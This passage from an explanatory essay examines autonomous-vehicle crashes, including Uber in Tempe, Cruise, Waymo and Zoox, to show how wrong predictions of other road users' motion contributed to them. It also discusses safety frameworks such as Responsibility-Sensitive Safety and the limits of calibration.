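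Cruise counted one such incident in more than 123,560 driverless left turns, or about eight per million. With only one event, the true rate could be as high as about 38 per million at the usual 95% confidence level. Even that is far below the 5% failure rate in the tests of calibrated regions, so a predictor could easily meet such a bound and still cause a crash like this one. The count also leaves out wrong forecasts that didn't end in a collision, which are probably much more common.

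Cruise's reports also don't explain why the driver left the turning lane. If the driver swerved because the taxi had just stopped at the mouth of the side street, the taxi's braking helped make its own forecast wrong, and the crash involved an *interaction shift*.

### A pedestrian in Tempe

The death of a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018 is much better documented. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at night, away from any crosswalk, when a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit her at 39 mph. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct the software's forecasts in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

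Uber's software classified each object and gave it a typical goal for its class. For example, it normally gave a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane. The software combined the goal with the object's recent positions to predict a path. It gave no goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, and it treated an unidentified object as stationary. Whenever an object's classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions.

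| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
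| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

She was walking across the road, but the software never predicted that she would keep crossing. Vu and Nguyen's balancing robot, which predicts that everything will keep its current velocity, would probably have made a better forecast if it had tracked her.

The failure began in perception, because the software never classified the woman crossing the road as a pedestrian. The wrong label led to a wrong forecast because the software also lost her earlier positions and had no goal for someone crossing there. The NTSB found that, even without such a goal, the software might have predicted the crossing from her velocity if it had continuously recognised her as a pedestrian.

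The car needed about 42 m to stop within the software's braking limits. It was about 48 m from the point of impact 2.6 seconds before the collision, so a correct forecast then would have left just enough room to stop. The software recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second. Uber had designed this delay to avoid violent reactions to false alarms, and expected the human operator to step in. By the end of the delay, full braking could no longer prevent the collision, so the software only began to slow the car gently.

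The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also blamed Uber's poor risk management. Uber had switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking, so little remained to prevent a crash if the forecast was wrong.

Uber's group later changed the software to include crossing outside a crosswalk among a pedestrian's possible goals and to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed. The group also removed the one-second delay. In the group's own simulation of the crash, software from September 2018 recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, predicted her path and braked early enough to avoid her.

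A calibrated error bound might not have revealed the problem in advance. Lindemann and colleagues' safety theorem assumes that the robot knows where everyone has been, but this car kept erasing that history. If engineers had calibrated the forecasts only on correctly labelled pedestrians, the measured errors would have left out anyone the software mistook for a vehicle. More driving wouldn't necessarily have helped either. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and their operators reported occasionally encountering people crossing outside a crosswalk.

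### A towed pickup and a driver who gave way

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that part of the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo taxi approached from behind and hit it. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo hit the same pickup. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) records no injuries and a software update to 444 vehicles.

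Waymo (2024) blamed a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two trucks for an incorrect prediction of the pickup's motion. A predictor that expects vehicles to travel roughly the way they point would make such a mistake. This looks like *misspecification* of how a towed vehicle moves rather than of what a driver wants. The second car ran similar software and hit the same pickup, which shows why a company can't treat its cars' errors as independent.

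A crash in Las Vegas on 8 April 2025 involving Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, was more like Cruise's. A passenger car slowly approached an empty Zoox robotaxi from the side. According to Carrier Management (2025), the robotaxi predicted that the car would continue, so it slowed and steered right. The car's driver instead stopped to let it pass, and the two vehicles collided.

Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) gives the cause as an "inaccurately confident prediction" at speeds above 40 mph. Of these reports, it comes closest to admitting that a probability was wrong, though it gives no number. The robotaxi needed to allow for both of the driver's options, as in contingency planning, until she showed which she would choose.

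Making every forecast less confident would cause other crashes by making cars brake harder than necessary. In April 2024, a Zoox test car braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist beside it, and a motorcycle hit the car from behind. Zoox also recalled software after that crash.

### School buses

Some laws don't let drivers rely on a forecast. In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, even if they can't see a child. In effect, they must always assume that a child could run into the road, however rarely it happens.

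NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 into Waymo cars passing stopped school buses (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). The school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 illegal passes by early December, and NPR reports that a student was still in the road during one of them. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus, then drove on before its signals had ended. The fault was therefore mainly a failure to follow the traffic rule, and a better forecast of children's movements would not have made the passes legal.

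Human assistants for self-driving cars can also misread a scene. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo stopped for a bus in Austin and prompted a remote assistant to confirm whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past, according to preliminary NTSB findings reported in Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

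By then Waymo had already updated its software. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the incidents happened after Waymo said all affected cars had it. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

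Another recall that month resembles the lost history in Tempe. A Waymo followed a police officer's directions at a junction, then collided with another vehicle after something briefly hid the officer from view (The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*). An instruction to stop still applies when the officer is out of sight, so the car has to keep it in memory.

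### A child in Santa Monica

On the morning of 23 January 2026, a Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She had got out of a car queued on the opposite side of the road and crossed quickly in front of it, behind a large SUV. The NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), gives the Waymo's speed as 17 mph before it braked. The girl reported minor injuries.

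Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the car detected the pedestrian as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to under 6 mph before hitting her. It adds that a peer-reviewed model predicts a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

Waymo doesn't name the model in that post, but its researchers have published one that fits the description. It is called NIEON, for a driver who is not impaired and whose eyes are always on the conflict. Engström, Liu and colleagues describe its response timing in *Modeling road user response timing in naturalistic traffic conflicts* (2022). In the model, a driver starts by expecting something harmless, such as the road staying clear, and responds some time after what they see begins to contradict this. The delay is longer if the evidence builds up slowly. The researchers fitted this delay to recordings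 of crashes and near misses. A simulation then makes the driver brake or swerve as a typical person would.

United Nations Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, uses a simpler reference driver for some of its scenarios. That driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive a risk and another 0.75 seconds to begin braking, however surprising the event is.

A driver who is never distracted, drunk or tired is a harder standard than the average motorist. But a model of this kind covers only the driver's *response* once the conflict begins, given the same position and speed. Waymo's phrase "in this same situation" suggests that its imaginary driver was also doing 17 mph. If she braked as hard as the Waymo, at 8 m/s², but started only about a quarter of a second later, she would hit the girl at 14 mph. The claimed advantage may therefore be no more than a slightly faster reaction.

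A careful driver might have been going slower. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car that slows from 17 to 6 mph could have stopped in the same distance from just under 16 mph. A 15 mph school zone had ended about 12 m before the crash site. If the car had still been doing 15 mph and had braked equally hard from the same point, it would have stopped before reaching her. The front right of the Waymo hit her, so she was nearly across and might have got clear if the car had arrived even slightly later.

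NHTSA says it will investigate whether the car showed appropriate caution during this earlier part of the drive, given the other children, the crossing guard and the double-parked vehicles nearby (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026). Neither agency has published a finding of fault. By Waymo's account, perception worked once the girl was visible, so the open question is whether the planner allowed enough for the possibility of a child the sensors couldn't yet see. A predictor that forecasts only the people it can track could not have forecast her movements before the sensors detected her.

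### Limits on what others may reasonably do

Engineers can deal with hidden or unlikely behaviour by agreeing in advance on what a car must be ready for. The best-known attempt is *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, or RSS. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). RSS turns rules of careful driving into formulas, including keeping a safe distance, giving way when another driver wrongly takes priority, and taking care where the view is limited.

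For a car following another in the same lane, the smallest safe gap is

$$d_{\min}=\max\left(0,\; v_r\rho+\tfrac12 a\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right).$$

Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars. The formula covers the case where the front car suddenly brakes at up to $b_{\max}$. The rear car may accelerate at up to $a$ during its response time $\rho$, and then brakes at $b_{\min}$ or harder. If both cars are doing 20 m/s, with $\rho=0.5$ s, $a=3$ m/s², $b_{\min}=4$ m/s² and $b_{\max}=8$ m/s², the gap must be at least 43 m. If the engineer assumes the front car can't brake harder than 6 m/s², 35 m is enough.

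IEEE 2846, a standard from 2022, lists the kinds of assumptions a safety model must make about other road users in common situations, such as how hard they may brake or how fast they may move sideways. It doesn't set the values, so developers or regulators have to decide, for example, whether to assume that the car in front brakes at no more than 6 or 8 m/s².

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is meant to guarantee that a car following its rules won't cause a collision as long as everyone else stays within the assumed limits. The guarantee isn't probabilistic and doesn't depend on a model of how people choose or on calibration data. The reasoning resembles a worst-case reachable set, except that RSS leaves out behaviour its designers consider unreasonable, so that cars can still move.

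Suppose a child runs out from one in every 1,000 queues of cars outside a school. A planner with a 1% collision threshold, like that of Fisac and colleagues' drone, could pass each queue without slowing. A rule that counts a running child as reasonably foreseeable would require the car to slow down every time.

Whether the promise covers the left-turn crash in San Francisco depends on what the designers count as reasonable driving. If their limit lets cars go straight on from a turning lane, the taxi would have waited for the oncoming car to pass, however unlikely that car was to go straight. Every taxi would then also have to wait for drivers who really are turning right. If the designers treat driving straight on from that lane at 40 mph as unreasonable, the promise doesn't cover the crash. Police found the other driver most at fault, but assigning fault doesn't protect anyone in the taxi.

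RSS wouldn't have fixed Uber's software either, because an assumed limit on how fast a pedestrian can walk doesn't help if the software has classified her as a stationary object.

### Missing probabilities

We can't use these records to compare the accuracy of rationality models and calibrated black boxes. The recall reports from Cruise and Waymo don't identify the type of predictor or give the probability of each path. Cruise left the cause blank for the left turn, and Waymo did the same for the towed pickup. The NTSB's detailed timeline for Tempe includes predicted paths but not their probabilities. Uber's list of goals partly resembles a rationality model, but the crash doesn't test the Boltzmann model because the NTSB describes no reward or rationality coefficient.

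Crash reports are also a biased sample. They leave out most of the wrong forecasts that did no harm, and they rarely include the number of similar encounters that went well, though Cruise gave that number for its left turns.

Overall crash rates don't show how well a car predicts what people will do. Waymo claims that its cars have 92% fewer crashes with pedestrian injuries than human drivers in the cities where it operates, and NPR notes that two independent analyses support its broader claim to be safer than human drivers. These comparisons measure the whole system of sensors, predictor, planner and brakes, so a car with excellent sensors and cautious braking could have a good record despite a mediocre predictor.

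To compare predictors, investigators would need to know which possibilities the software considered at every moment before the crash, and what probability it gave each one. They would also need the same information for ordinary encounters, to check whether the probabilities were calibrated. For example, if the software gave a right turn a probability of 66% in 1,000 encounters, about 660 of those drivers should have turned right.
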